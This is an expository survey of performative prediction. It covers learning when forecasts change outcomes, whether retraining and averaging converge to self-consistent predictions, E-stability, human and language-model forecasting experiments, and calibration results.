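### Correcting old data for a known response

Data collected before any model was in use contain no predictions, so knowledge of the response to predictions has to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier trial. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, by Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, shows how to combine such knowledge with old data.

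Their main setting has yes-or-no labels and descriptions that don't change. Let q be the probability of "yes" for a given description before deployment. After deployment, the probability becomes

a₁q + a₂ if the model predicts "yes", and

a₃q + a₄ if it predicts "no".

The learner knows the numbers a₁ to a₄, which are the same for every case, but doesn't know q. Each case's response function therefore has only two values, both linear in q.

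Suppose, for illustration, that a school tutors every student whom its model predicts will fail, and that tutoring halves the risk of failing. Then a₁ = 0.5, a₃ = 1, and the other two numbers are 0. The school has records only from before it offered tutoring. It can still estimate how often a model would be wrong once in use, by charging the model these costs on the old records:

| Prediction | Cost if the student failed | Cost if the student passed |
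|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Pass" | 1 | 0 |

The 0.5 appears because half of the students who failed would have passed with tutoring, making the prediction "fail" wrong. In general, the loss is 1 − a₂ − a₁y for predicting "yes" and a₄ + a₃y for predicting "no", where y is 1 if the old label was "yes" and 0 otherwise. The average loss over the old records is an unbiased estimate of the performative risk, even though all the records predate deployment.

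Each old record can therefore test every candidate model at once, as in ordinary learning. With 1,000 candidates, an error margin of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, a standard calculation shows that about 9,800 old records are enough for the school. It would need the same number if tutoring had no effect. (The earlier figure of 231 examples assumed that one candidate was perfect.)

For infinite families of models, Kirev and colleagues use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a family can fit random labels. The correction multiplies this complexity by at most a constant, so if the uncorrected complexity shrinks towards zero as the data grow, the corrected one does too. Any family that is PAC learnable in the ordinary sense therefore remains so under these shifts.

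The corrected method aims for low performative risk, which may not be what the school wants. Suppose a student has a 60% risk of failing without tutoring. If the model predicts "fail", tutoring halves the risk to 30%, and the prediction is wrong 70% of the time. Predicting "pass" is wrong only 60% of the time, so the method predicts "pass" and the student gets no tutoring. It predicts "fail" only for students whose original risk is above two thirds.

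Low performative risk also differs from self-consistency. In one experiment on credit data, Kirev and colleagues set the probability of "yes" to 0.8q after a prediction of "yes" and to 0.48q + 0.52 after a prediction of "no". When q is below 0.625, either prediction makes the opposite label the more likely outcome, so neither is self-consistent. A method that repeatedly refitted the model to the shifted labels switched back and forth between two classifiers. Predicting "yes" exactly when q is above 0.375 still minimizes the corrected risk.

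Suppose the learner knows each of the four numbers only to within an interval, and the widths of the intervals add up to w. The chosen model's performative risk can then exceed the best achievable by up to 2w, or by up to w if the learner uses the midpoints, plus the usual sampling error. Kirev and colleagues also prove that for any learning algorithm there are cases where the excess is at least w/4 with probability at least one half. More data from before deployment can't lower this bound, because such data contain no information about the response.

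They extend the method to shifts that change descriptions as well as labels. The learner weights each old record by how much more or less common such a case becomes after deployment. This requires that the learner know the weights, that no weight exceed a fixed limit, and that deployment create no cases that were impossible before. After a reviewer found an error in the original proof, the paper's 2026 revision added the condition that a case's weight may depend on the model only through the model's prediction for that case.

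The added condition is so restrictive that the extension leaves out much of strategic classification. Suppose a firm hires every candidate with a test score above some cut-off. Raising the cut-off slightly changes the prediction only for candidates right at the cut-off, so under this condition it can change only the share of candidates with those scores. But the shares at all scores have to add up to 100%, so that share can't change either. In reality, a higher cut-off would lead some candidates to study harder and raise their scores.

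Kirev and colleagues ran experiments on 5,000 synthetic cases, credit records and Californian census data on income. In each experiment, they simulated the shift and gave the learner the correct parameters. The corrected method did about as well as ordinary training when the effect was weak and better when it was strong, reaching up to 100% accuracy. When the effect is at full strength in the synthetic data, every case predicted positive becomes positive, so a model that always predicts "positive" is never wrong. These results support the correction formula, but they don't show whether real responses follow it.

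### Knowing only how many people react

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) asks what a learner can guarantee with much less knowledge. In one example, a company tests a route-planning app on drivers in San Francisco and then releases it across the whole Bay Area. Drivers in both groups may react to its predictions, possibly in different ways. The company doesn't know how they will react. It assumes only that small changes in the model or the current data produce small changes in the data that follow, and it counts the number m of the n drivers in its sample who changed their behaviour.

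In the worst case, drivers in the sample make the predictions come true, while drivers in general make them false. Suppose the app would be wrong 20% of the time if nobody reacted. If 10% of the drivers in the sample turn wrong predictions into right ones, the company measures an error rate of 10%. If 10% of all drivers then turn right predictions into wrong ones, the app is wrong 30% of the time. The company has underestimated the error rate by 20 points, although only a tenth of each group reacted.

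The proof likewise limits how far the reactions can have moved the data, then compares the lowest error over all samples within that distance with the highest error over all populations within it. The resulting bounds have a sampling term, which shrinks as n grows, and a term that grows with the response rate m/n. If m/n stays fixed as n grows, the bounds never fall to zero. They can also grow exponentially with the number of times the company retrains the model on the sample.

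Rodemann and colleagues conclude that changing the world makes it harder to learn from it. For example, a job centre that sends more of its clients on training courses helps more people, but it changes more of its own records and gets a weaker guarantee for new clients. They recommend deploying the model fitted before anyone reacted, and using later rounds only to estimate what share of people react. Averaging that share over all the rounds gives a guarantee at least as tight as using the largest share from any round.

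This trade-off arises only if we treat every reaction as damage of an unknown kind. The lender in the earlier example had the opposite problem, because its predictions had varied too little to reveal their effects. If an institution records its predictions and assigns some of them at random, it can learn about the response function from the reactions, and stronger reactions are easier to detect.

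Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the size of their bounds with a 2% sample of German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. They fitted a model to predict which of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012 would stay unemployed. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. The bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that the refitted model's average logarithmic loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by no more than 0.3. This guarantee is loose, since a model that predicts 50% for everyone has a loss of only 0.69. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of the 0.3 and the changes in features for the other 0.29, so a larger sample would hardly tighten the bound.

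The paper presents this as an illustration, because applying the bounds properly would require a history of past predictions, which is rarely available. It also simulates a job centre that takes a group of 41,585 people and sends those with the highest predicted risk on courses that always lead to a job. The share sent on courses ranges from 1% to 50%, and the bound becomes weaker as that share grows.

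When only the sample reacts, the target is ordinary accuracy on people who haven't reacted. When the population reacts too, the main measure is the *performative excess risk*, which compares the deployed model with the best model for the data that the deployed model produces. It is zero exactly when no other model would do better on those data. This is the condition for stability, so the measure is closer to self-consistency than to low performative risk. The bound limits how far a model can be from stable, but it doesn't help find a stable one.

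### One trial, many goals

Kim and Perdomo's method learns from predictions assigned to students uniformly at random. It doesn't need a known response or a limit on how many people react. But an existing warning system doesn't assign predictions this way, and Kim and Perdomo leave learning from its records as an open problem.

The learned model is called a *performative omnipredictor* because it can be used to choose predictions for any loss in a chosen collection. Suppose the model gives a student a 90% chance of graduating if the school predicts 60%, because that prediction brings extra help, and an 80% chance if the school predicts 80%. A school that minimises squared error will announce 80%, which has an expected loss of 0.16 compared with 0.18 for announcing 60%, whereas a school that wants as many graduates as possible will announce 60%.

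The average loss computed from the model must be close to the real average loss for every loss in the collection and every rule in a reference set. The same must hold for the rules the model recommends.

For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the model gives its recommended rule a loss of 0.20. The real loss of that rule is then at most 0.21. The recommended rule has the lowest loss according to the model, so the model gives every reference rule a loss of at least 0.20, and the real loss of each is at least 0.19. The recommended rule's real loss is therefore at most 0.02 higher than that of the best reference rule.

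The algorithm uses supervised learning to look for a rule that fails a test. For each student in the trial, it multiplies the difference between the actual loss and the model's expected loss by the number of possible predictions. It treats the result as the cost of giving that student the prediction she received, and sets the cost of every other prediction to zero. A rule's average cost across students estimates how wrong the model is about that rule. Because the costs assigned to each student's possible predictions are the same for every rule, a standard algorithm for *cost-sensitive classification*, in which some mistakes count more than others, can search for the rule with the largest discrepancy.

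The final model's size depends on how complicated the losses and rules are, not the students' responses. The guarantee can also extend to districts with a different mix of students if the designers specify the possible mixes before training, but not to districts where students with the same description respond differently.

The target is low performative risk for every loss in the collection. None of these losses can measure self-consistency, because for a given announcement ŷ the average loss is linear in the true probability p, while the squared gap (ŷ − p)² is quadratic in p.

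### When part of the population doesn't respond

Some depositors never read the newspaper, and some borrowers don't know that a model scored them. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe such cases with the mixture

(1 − w)D(θ) + wP,

where D is the usual distribution map, P is a distribution that doesn't depend on the model, and w is the share of the data that comes from P. In their full framework, w and P can change over time, because their main interest is in populations that also drift for outside reasons. Data from before deployment remain valid for P if it is fixed, but the learner has to find out about D by deploying models.

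If some of the population doesn't respond to predictions, the stable and optimal models are closer together. In the biased-coin example, the stable model had θ = 0.25 and the optimal one had θ = 0.333. If half of the coins don't respond, these values fall to 0.222 and 0.25. A model fitted to data without any feedback would have θ = 0.2, so ignoring the feedback also does less harm than when every coin responds.

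But a stable model may now be accurate only on average. At θ = 0.222, the model predicts 72.2% heads for coins marked +1, and 72.2% of them come up heads. Among these coins, the ones that respond come up heads 74.4% of the time and the others 70%. If the description doesn't show which coins respond, no single prediction can be accurate for both groups.

Stable and optimal models are also easier to find when a share w of the data doesn't respond to the model. If all the data respond, retraining is sure to reach a stable model when the stretching factor ρ is below 1. Lee and Zrnic show that (1 − w)ρ below 1 is enough, so if half of the data don't respond, the feedback can be up to twice as strong. If (1 − w)ρ is at most 1/2 and the distribution map meets a further technical condition, the performative risk is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a model that is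 only locally best.

Lee and Zrnic address both targets, and measure success by a learner's total performative risk minus that of the stable or optimal models. But in the earlier example, the only stable model had the highest risk of all, so every other model would beat it by this measure without being self-consistent. Their proof for retraining gives a more direct guarantee that, if P and w are fixed, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most (1 − w)ρ.

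One experiment tested retraining on a data set of 30,000 credit-card holders, with some simulated borrowers who adjusted their descriptions to raise their scores and others who did not. When the group that did not adjust stayed the same in every round, making it a larger share of borrowers reduced the total excess loss relative to the stable models. When that group changed at random each round, making it a larger share increased the total excess loss, because each retrained model was fitted to a group that had already changed.

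## Does repeated retraining settle on a self-consistent prediction?

Most institutions refit their model from time to time as new data come in, rather than running trials or estimating a response function. Each new model changes the data used to fit the next one. A model is stable if refitting returns the same model, and if a stable model is free to make any prediction, its predictions are fixed points. Whether refitting reaches a stable model depends partly on the response and partly on how much of the past data the learner uses. Averaging over all the data seen so far can lead to a stable model in cases where refitting to only the latest data does not.

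### Refitting to the latest data

Suppose the newspaper that forecasts bank runs publishes one forecast for a large number of identical banks, counts the runs, and publishes the observed frequency as its next forecast. Each round then replaces the forecast p with r(p). In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, where the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the result depends on the first forecast.

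| Round | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

The pattern follows from the slope of r at each fixed point. Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from it by that slope. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so forecasts near these points move closer. The slope at 0.6 is 1.225, so a forecast that is slightly off moves further away. Every starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every one above 0.6 leads to 0.9.

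The newspaper's first guess therefore determines whether 10% or 90% of the banks suffer a run, and the procedure has no step that compares the two results.

With fewer banks, the outcome also depends on luck. If the newspaper starts at 0.62 and observes 100 banks, it expects about 62 runs, but more than one time in four it will see fewer than 60, and its forecast will start moving towards 0.1 instead.

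### When retraining is sure to converge

For whole models, retraining is sure to converge if the stretching factor ρ is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues, who proved this, write the factor as

ρ = εβ/γ.

Here ε is how sensitive the data are to the model (L in the earlier formula), β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how fast its slope can change, and γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature (α in the earlier formula). Perdomo and colleagues measure changes in the data by the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance the cases in one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

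The proof is short when the model has a single parameter. Let G(θ) be the best model for the data that θ produces, so retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Let θ and θ′ be two models.

1. On the data from θ, the average loss is lowest at G(θ), so its slope there is zero. Because the curvature is at least γ, the slope at G(θ′) has a size of at least γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)|.
2. On the data from θ′, the slope at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the best model for those data.
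3. The two sets of data are at most ε|θ − θ′| apart, so switching from one to the other changes the slope at G(θ′) by at most βε|θ − θ′|.

Together these give γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ βε|θ − θ′|, and dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. If ρ is below 1, Banach's theorem applies. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance.

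In the bank run, ρ is about 1.25 under squared error, so the theorem doesn't apply, yet retraining still converges from almost every starting forecast.

But none of the three ingredients can simply be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no curvature, in which θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. Retraining holds y fixed, so the loss is a straight line in θ and is lowest at one end of the range. If θ is positive, y is positive and retraining moves θ to −1. If θ is negative, retraining moves it to 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the feedback, although θ = 0 is stable.

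Adding a penalty of ½γθ² to this loss gives it curvature. If ρ is below 1, the best reply to θ becomes −ρθ, and successive models are 1, −ρ, ρ², −ρ³ and so on, approaching 0. At ρ = 1, they again alternate between 1 and −1. Penalties on large parameters are common in machine learning for other reasons, and here they also dampen the feedback. For most losses, however, the penalty changes which model is stable.

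### Retraining on samples

Real learners train on samples rather than whole distributions. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on samples still brings the model within a distance δ of the stable one and keeps it there, if ρ is below ½ and each round supplies enough cases. Their bound requires on the order of (1/(εδ))^m cases per round, where m is the number of quantities recorded for each case. When m is 10, halving δ multiplies the requirement by about a thousand. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer cases are enough for a single frequency, such as the share of banks with a run.

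Sampling errors also carry over between rounds, because an error in this month's model changes next month's data. Next month's model keeps part of that error and adds a new one. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how these errors accumulate. If there is one parameter and each round passes on 80% of the existing error, the typical error in the long run is 1.67 times what the latest sample alone would produce. A 95% confidence interval computed from the latest sample, as if the data didn't depend on earlier models, would then cover the stable value only about 76% of the time.

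One of their test cases is a router for large language models. The current router determines which responses the system samples, and those responses become the training data for the next version. As in the arithmetic above, ordinary confidence regions in their experiments often missed the stable model, even after many rounds of retraining. So a developer can be overconfident about where the fixed point is even after the model stops changing.

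### Averaging over the whole past

Let β now be a belief about some quantity, such as a price relative to its usual level, and suppose that acting on the belief makes the quantity equal to 1 − 2β. (Economists use β for beliefs; it is unrelated to the smoothness β above.) The only fixed point is 1/3. The table compares a learner that adopts the latest outcome as its new belief with one that averages all outcomes so far, counting its first belief as one observation.

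| Round | Belief, latest outcome only | Outcome | Belief, average of the past | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −5 | 11 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both learners observe the same kind of data and neither knows the response. They differ only in how far they move. If a learner moves a fraction w of the way from its belief to the outcome, and the response is a straight line with slope s, then its distance from the fixed point is multiplied by

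1 − w(1 − s).

A learner that uses only the latest outcome has w = 1, so this factor is simply s, here −2. The averaging learner has w = 1/2 in the first update, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Its first update therefore multiplies the distance by −1/2, and its second multiplies it by 0, which puts the prediction exactly on the fixed point. That exact landing is a coincidence of this slope, but the averaging learner converges for any slope below 1, because w eventually becomes small enough for the factor to lie between 0 and 1.

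If s is above 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every positive w, and smaller steps only slow the learner's move away from the self-consistent prediction. To converge, a learner that uses only the latest outcome needs a slope between −1 and 1, so strong feedback of either kind, self-defeating or self-reinforcing, stops it. The averaging learner only needs a slope below 1, so only strong self-reinforcing feedback prevents it from converging.

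Averaging also works in the election with a strong underdog effect, where a pollster who kept publishing the last result made larger and larger errors. A pollster who starts at 55% and then publishes the average of that forecast and all the results so far would publish 51.25%, then 51.9%, and would soon be very close to the accurate forecast of 52%.

A belief can settle down without reaching a fixed point, however. Under the all-or-nothing deposit guarantee, for example, no forecast is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues use a response of this kind to show that retraining can alternate between 0 and 1 forever. An averaging newspaper that starts at 0 would publish 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching 0.5. A run follows each forecast of exactly 0.5 but not the forecasts just above it, so each forecast stays wrong by about a half even though the forecasts match the long-run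 frequency. This is a first hint that a mixture of models can be stable where no single model is.

### Believed and actual laws of motion

Economists have studied averaging learners since the 1980s to find out how people could arrive at rational expectations without being told them. The standard treatment is Marcet and Sargent's *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models* (1989).

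A simple case is the *cobweb model* of a farm market, which takes its name from the pattern that prices trace on a supply-and-demand diagram. The wheat market from earlier is an example, once we add some noise. The price is then

12 − 0.5β + noise,

where β is the price that farmers expect and the noise stands for weather and other accidents. The farmers now make their own forecast, by averaging past prices, but the fixed point is still 8 dollars.

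More generally, people believe in a relationship rather than a single number. They might think that the price of wheat equals β times last month's rainfall, plus noise, which is their *perceived law of motion*. They estimate β by *least squares*, a standard way to fit a line to data, and plant accordingly. Their planting affects the price, so the price actually equals T(β) times the rainfall, plus noise. This is the *actual law of motion*. The map T acts as the response function, with a believed coefficient in place of an announced probability. At a fixed point of T, people believe the relationship that their own behaviour creates, which economists call a *rational expectations equilibrium*.

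Marcet and Sargent show that a differential equation determines where such learners can end up. In the cobweb case, after t observations, a new one moves the average by about

(1/t) × (T(β) − β + noise).

Over the next t/10 observations, β hardly changes if t is large, and most of the noise cancels out. What remains is a steady drift in the direction of T(β) − β. If we measure time by the sum of the step sizes, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the path of beliefs looks more and more like a solution of

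dβ/dt = T(β) − β.

In this equation, t is rescaled time, which grows only as the logarithm of the number of observations. With several variables, least squares also rescales each step by how much the variables vary, but Marcet and Sargent prove that the simple equation still determines whether a fixed point is locally stable.

A fixed point is *E-stable*, short for expectationally stable, if solutions that start near it return to it. For a single belief, this means that the slope of T there is below 1, the same condition as for the averaging learner above. When T maps several beliefs at once, the fixed point is E-stable if the real part of every *eigenvalue* of T there is below 1. The eigenvalues are the factors by which T stretches small deviations in certain directions, and they can be complex numbers if T also rotates the deviations. Marcet and Sargent note that a fixed point can be E-stable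 even when repeatedly replacing β with T(β) fails to converge.

But averaging doesn't always find a fixed point. In several dimensions, even small steps can circle one forever or move away from it, and the PPAD-hardness results suggest that no fast method works for every response.

### Why learners never reach an unstable fixed point

Under Marcet and Sargent's conditions, beliefs can converge only to a fixed point. Suppose they approached some other value, where T(β) − β is, say, 0.2. Each step would push β up by about 0.2/t on average. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, these pushes would eventually move β away from that value. This argument doesn't apply to the deposit guarantee only because the guarantee's response jumps, whereas Marcet and Sargent assume that T is smooth.

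They also prove that beliefs converge to an unstable fixed point with probability zero. The drift is zero at such a point, so a belief exactly there would stay put if there were no noise. But each observation contains some noise, which pushes the belief to one side, and the drift then pushes it further in the same direction. The belief could converge to the point only if later noise cancelled every such push.

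So if the newspaper averages over all the banks it has covered, it will settle at 0.1 or 0.9, not at 0.6, where the slope is 1.225. Which one it settles at depends on its first forecast and on early luck. Suppose it starts at 0.5, counts this as one observation, and covers one bank at a time. If the first bank has a run, the forecast rises to 0.75; otherwise it falls to 0.25. Two newspapers with the same method and the same first forecast can therefore settle on different forecasts for identical banks, and both forecasts will be accurate.

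Later luck matters much less. If the average stands at 0.75 after 1,000 banks, it would take 250 banks in a row without a run to bring it down to 0.6. If a newspaper instead refits to small, fresh samples, an unusual sample can always move it from one fixed point to the other.

### What economists mean by "learnable"

Evans and McGough (2023), in *Social learning and expectational stability*, state the *E-stability principle*, which holds that least squares and closely related learning methods converge to an equilibrium if it is E-stable and not if it is E-unstable. In their simplest model, where T is a straight line, beliefs converge to the equilibrium with probability one if the slope is below 1 and with probability zero if it is above 1. Economists use the principle to choose among equilibria when a model has several.

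E-stability concerns only the limit, so unlike PAC learnability, it doesn't specify how many examples are enough for a chosen accuracy. Convergence can be extremely slow. With a slope of s, the drift shrinks the distance to the fixed point in proportion to t^−(1 − s). If s = 0.95, halving the distance takes about a million times as many observations as the learner already has. A market could meet the theorem's conditions and still be far from equilibrium after centuries of daily prices.

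Instability can be just as slow to appear. Evans and McGough study *social learning*, in which people copy forecasts that would have had smaller errors over all of history, with occasional random changes. Other economists had simulated an economy whose central bank responds weakly to inflation, and their results suggested that social learning could stabilise an equilibrium that least squares would leave. Evans and McGough prove, for a simpler model, that E-stability does govern social learning, but that beliefs can leave an unstable equilibrium so slowly that even very long simulations don't show it. They call this "stable instability".

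E-stability is also a local condition, so a learner far from the fixed point may never come near it. An unlucky run of data may also push an estimate into a region where the model makes no sense, such as where prices explode. To prevent this, Marcet and Sargent sometimes add a *projection facility*, a rule that resets any estimate that leaves a chosen region. They interpret it as people ignoring observations that conflict too strongly with their prior views. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, an online lecture on the theorem, stresses that E-stability does not guarantee convergence without such conditions.

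The theorem also requires that people's regression include every variable that affects the price. Otherwise, the results don't apply in this form. Using least squares also means treating the law of motion as constant. That assumption is false while people are learning, because their changing beliefs keep altering the law of motion, and it becomes nearly true only as those beliefs settle.

The principle also does not cover every sensible way of learning. In *Generalized Stochastic Gradient Learning*, Evans, Honkapohja and Williams (2005) examine a simpler rule, a basic form of the method used to train neural networks. It moves each coefficient in proportion to the latest error times the matching variable. The size of its steps depends on the units of measurement, so recording rainfall in inches instead of millimetres changes how it learns. In models where people forecast future values using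 two or more outside variables, the rule can fail to converge to an E-stable equilibrium, and it can converge to one that is not E-stable. In cobweb models, the condition for the rule to converge is the same as the condition for E-stability.

Learners who suspect that the world is changing may deliberately discount old data by giving the latest observation a fixed weight w, which economists call a *constant gain*. In the 1 − 2β example, any w below 2/3 keeps the learner from diverging. But because w never shrinks, noise keeps moving the belief around the fixed point, and a larger w makes these movements larger. A designer who retrains often on recent data accepts them in order to adapt faster.

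### Testing the theory on people

In 1986 Robert Lucas argued that economists should treat the stability of equilibria as a hypothesis to test in experiments. They have since done so in *learning-to-forecast experiments*, where participants predict a price and a computer calculates the price from their predictions.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two markets that differed only in the direction of the feedback. They ran the experiment in Amsterdam in 2003 with 78 participants, mostly students, in 13 groups of six. Six groups were in a market like that of the wheat farmers, where the price was

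(20/21) × (123 − average prediction) + noise.

The other seven were in a market like that for shares, where people who expect a high price buy more and so raise it. There the price was

(20/21) × (average prediction + 3) + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. In both markets the only fixed point is 60, and the slopes are −20/21 and 20/21.

Each group played for 50 rounds. Participants received only a verbal description of the market. They saw past prices and their own predictions, but not other participants' predictions. They earned the most for an exact prediction and nothing if they were off by seven or more.

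*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an early account of the experiment, reports that prices in the negative-feedback markets swung widely at first and then settled close to 60, in most cases well before the tenth round. In the positive-feedback markets, participants agreed with each other almost at once, but not on 60. Prices usually drifted slowly above and below 60, and some came close only towards the end. A 2006 version of the article by Heemeijer and colleagues reports that prices were significantly closer to 60 in the negative-feedback markets than in the positive-feedback markets in 44 of the 48 rounds after the second. It also reports that participants in the positive-feedback markets coordinated quickly but that prices converged slowly.

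Both slopes lie between −1 and 1, so either kind of learner would eventually reach 60 in either market, but at very different speeds. The table shows how much of the initial error would remain if everyone in a group learned the same way and there were no noise.

| Market | Method | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Latest price only | 61% | 9% |
| Negative feedback | Average of the past | 0.05% | almost none |
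| Positive feedback | Latest price only | 61% | 9% |
| Positive feedback | Average of the past | 91% | 85% |

In the negative-feedback markets, people did much better than a learner that uses only the latest price and somewhat worse than one that averages. In the positive-feedback markets, the theory predicts slow convergence, so observing it doesn't count against E-stability. The oscillations count against both simple learners, because with a positive slope each would approach 60 from one side and, apart from noise, never pass it.

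The participants' predictions help to explain the oscillations. Heemeijer and colleagues fitted simple rules to each person's predictions and found that people in the positive-feedback markets extrapolated trends, on average adding about two thirds of the latest price change to their forecast. People in the negative-feedback markets mostly ignored trends. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2013), in *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets*, reproduced this difference with a model in which people switch to whichever rule has worked best recently. Following the trend works well under positive feedback because others who follow it keep it going. Under negative feedback, a shared forecast of a rise makes the price fall, so people abandon the rule.

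Incentives did little to correct predictions in the positive-feedback markets. If everyone predicts 70, the price will be about 69.5, an error no larger than the usual noise, and each participant still earns more than 99% of the maximum. Hommes calls such situations "almost self-fulfilling". In the negative-feedback market, a shared prediction of 70 produces a price of about 50.5, and participants earn nothing. When the slope of the response is close to 1, a wide range of predictions is nearly self-consistent, and a forecaster who checks only her own accuracy has little reason to change her prediction if it falls in that range.

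In a later experiment, prices moved away from an equilibrium that is stable under most learning theories. For *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab* (2025), Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues asked 234 people, again in groups of six, to predict two prices that affected each other. Participants had to predict two rounds ahead, as investors do when they care about the resale price. The researchers varied the largest eigenvalue of the feedback and set both equilibrium prices at 13.

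With an eigenvalue of 0.7, prices after the first ten rounds were on average 0.7 away from equilibrium. With 0.95, they were about 28 away. Slow convergence can't explain this, because the first predictions had to lie between 0 and 20, so no group could start that far from 13. With 1.1, where theory also predicts instability, some groups ended up at the upper limit of 100, some at 0, and others kept oscillating. From a model fitted to these data, Hennequin and colleagues estimate that instability begins when the real part of the eigenvalue reaches about 0.85, provided the feedback doesn't also rotate deviations too strongly. When people extrapolate trends, therefore, feedback must be weaker than E-stability requires for prices to converge.

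### Repeating the experiment with language models

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the 2003 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. They used the same price formulas, groups of six copies of one model, and nearly the same instructions. Every copy saw all past prices, and the researchers varied how many of its own earlier explanations it could also see.

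With three earlier explanations and a high level of randomness, the results were as follows.

| Forecasters | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | Close to 60 within about 10 rounds | Swings around 60, sometimes settling late |
| GPT-4 | Close to 60 in 10 to 15 rounds | Settles quickly, slightly above 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | Close to 60 in about 25 rounds, after repeated swings | Large, slow swings without settling |

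Like people, both models extrapolated trends under positive feedback and not under negative feedback. GPT-4 did so about as strongly as people, and GPT-3.5 more strongly. But copies of the same model behaved more alike than different people do. GPT-4 failed to converge in either market when its only memory was its latest explanation.

One bubble among the GPT-3.5 copies ended by accident. Prices had been rising for many rounds when one copy wrote that it expected a further rise, but gave a forecast 2.5 below its previous one. This stopped the increase, and the other copies gradually began to predict a decline. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the low forecast to the randomness setting. Nothing else in the response would have turned the price at that point, so the bubble might have lasted longer with less randomness.

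Other designs give calmer markets. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade an asset rather than only forecast its price. Unlike human traders, the models generally priced it near its fundamental value. Newer reasoning models also tend to forecast near the fundamental value. If every forecaster already expects the fixed point, the market starts there, which hardly tests whether the fixed point is stable under learning. A harder test would mix models from different developers with people who follow trends, because a forecaster who expects a price of 60 will be wrong whenever enough of the others expect 70.

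## What can be guaranteed without assumptions about how the world responds?

The theorems about retraining and averaging all restrict how the world can respond to a forecast. Banach's condition requires the response to be weak, and the theory of E-stability requires it to be smooth. The all-or-nothing deposit guarantee, under which a run is certain if the forecast is at most 1/2 and impossible if it is higher, meets neither requirement. A few results hold for every response, including this one. They all concern averages over many forecasts, so their value depends on what information is lost in averaging.

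### Calibration and external regret

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every probability p she announces, the event happens in a fraction p of those cases. Suppose she announces p on n(p) occasions and the event happens on m(p) of them. Her *calibration error* is the sum of |m(p) − p·n(p)| over all the values of p she announces. If she announces a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 36 of them, those days add 6 to the error. A forecasting method is calibrated in the long run if its error per forecast shrinks to zero, which means that its total error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, T.

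Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day, although the first has a mean squared error of 0 and the second has one of 0.25. *Calibeating* splits the squared error into a calibration part and a part that measures how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Only the second part is evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration part small.

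*External regret* compares a learner with a fixed alternative. If the learner deploys model θ_t in round t and then observes data z_t, its external regret after T rounds is

Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ(z_t; θ).

External regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. A *no-regret* algorithm keeps this difference growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever data arrive. If an event happens on half the days, a forecaster who says 50% every day has no regret under squared error against other constant forecasts, since none of them would have done better on the same data. External regret ignores that the alternative forecasts would have produced different data, which policy regret takes into account.

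### Outcomes that react to the forecast

Dawid (1982) proved that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain that she will turn out to be calibrated. He doubted that any forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of events, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Suppose that after a forecast p, it rains with probability f(p), where f has no fixed point, so f(p) never equals p. Oakes chose a function that adds 1/2 to any forecast up to 1/2 and turns a higher forecast p into 1 − p. It then rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and any other forecast the forecaster keeps using also differs from the frequency of rain.

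Some of these mismatches are too small to notice, such as when a forecast of 50.1% leads to rain 49.9% of the time. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes an example by Dawid in which the mismatch is always large. It rains if the forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 1/2. All days with the same forecast have the same weather, so their errors can't cancel, and the calibration error after T days is at least T/2. This is the same response as the deposit guarantee, except when the forecast is exactly 1/2.

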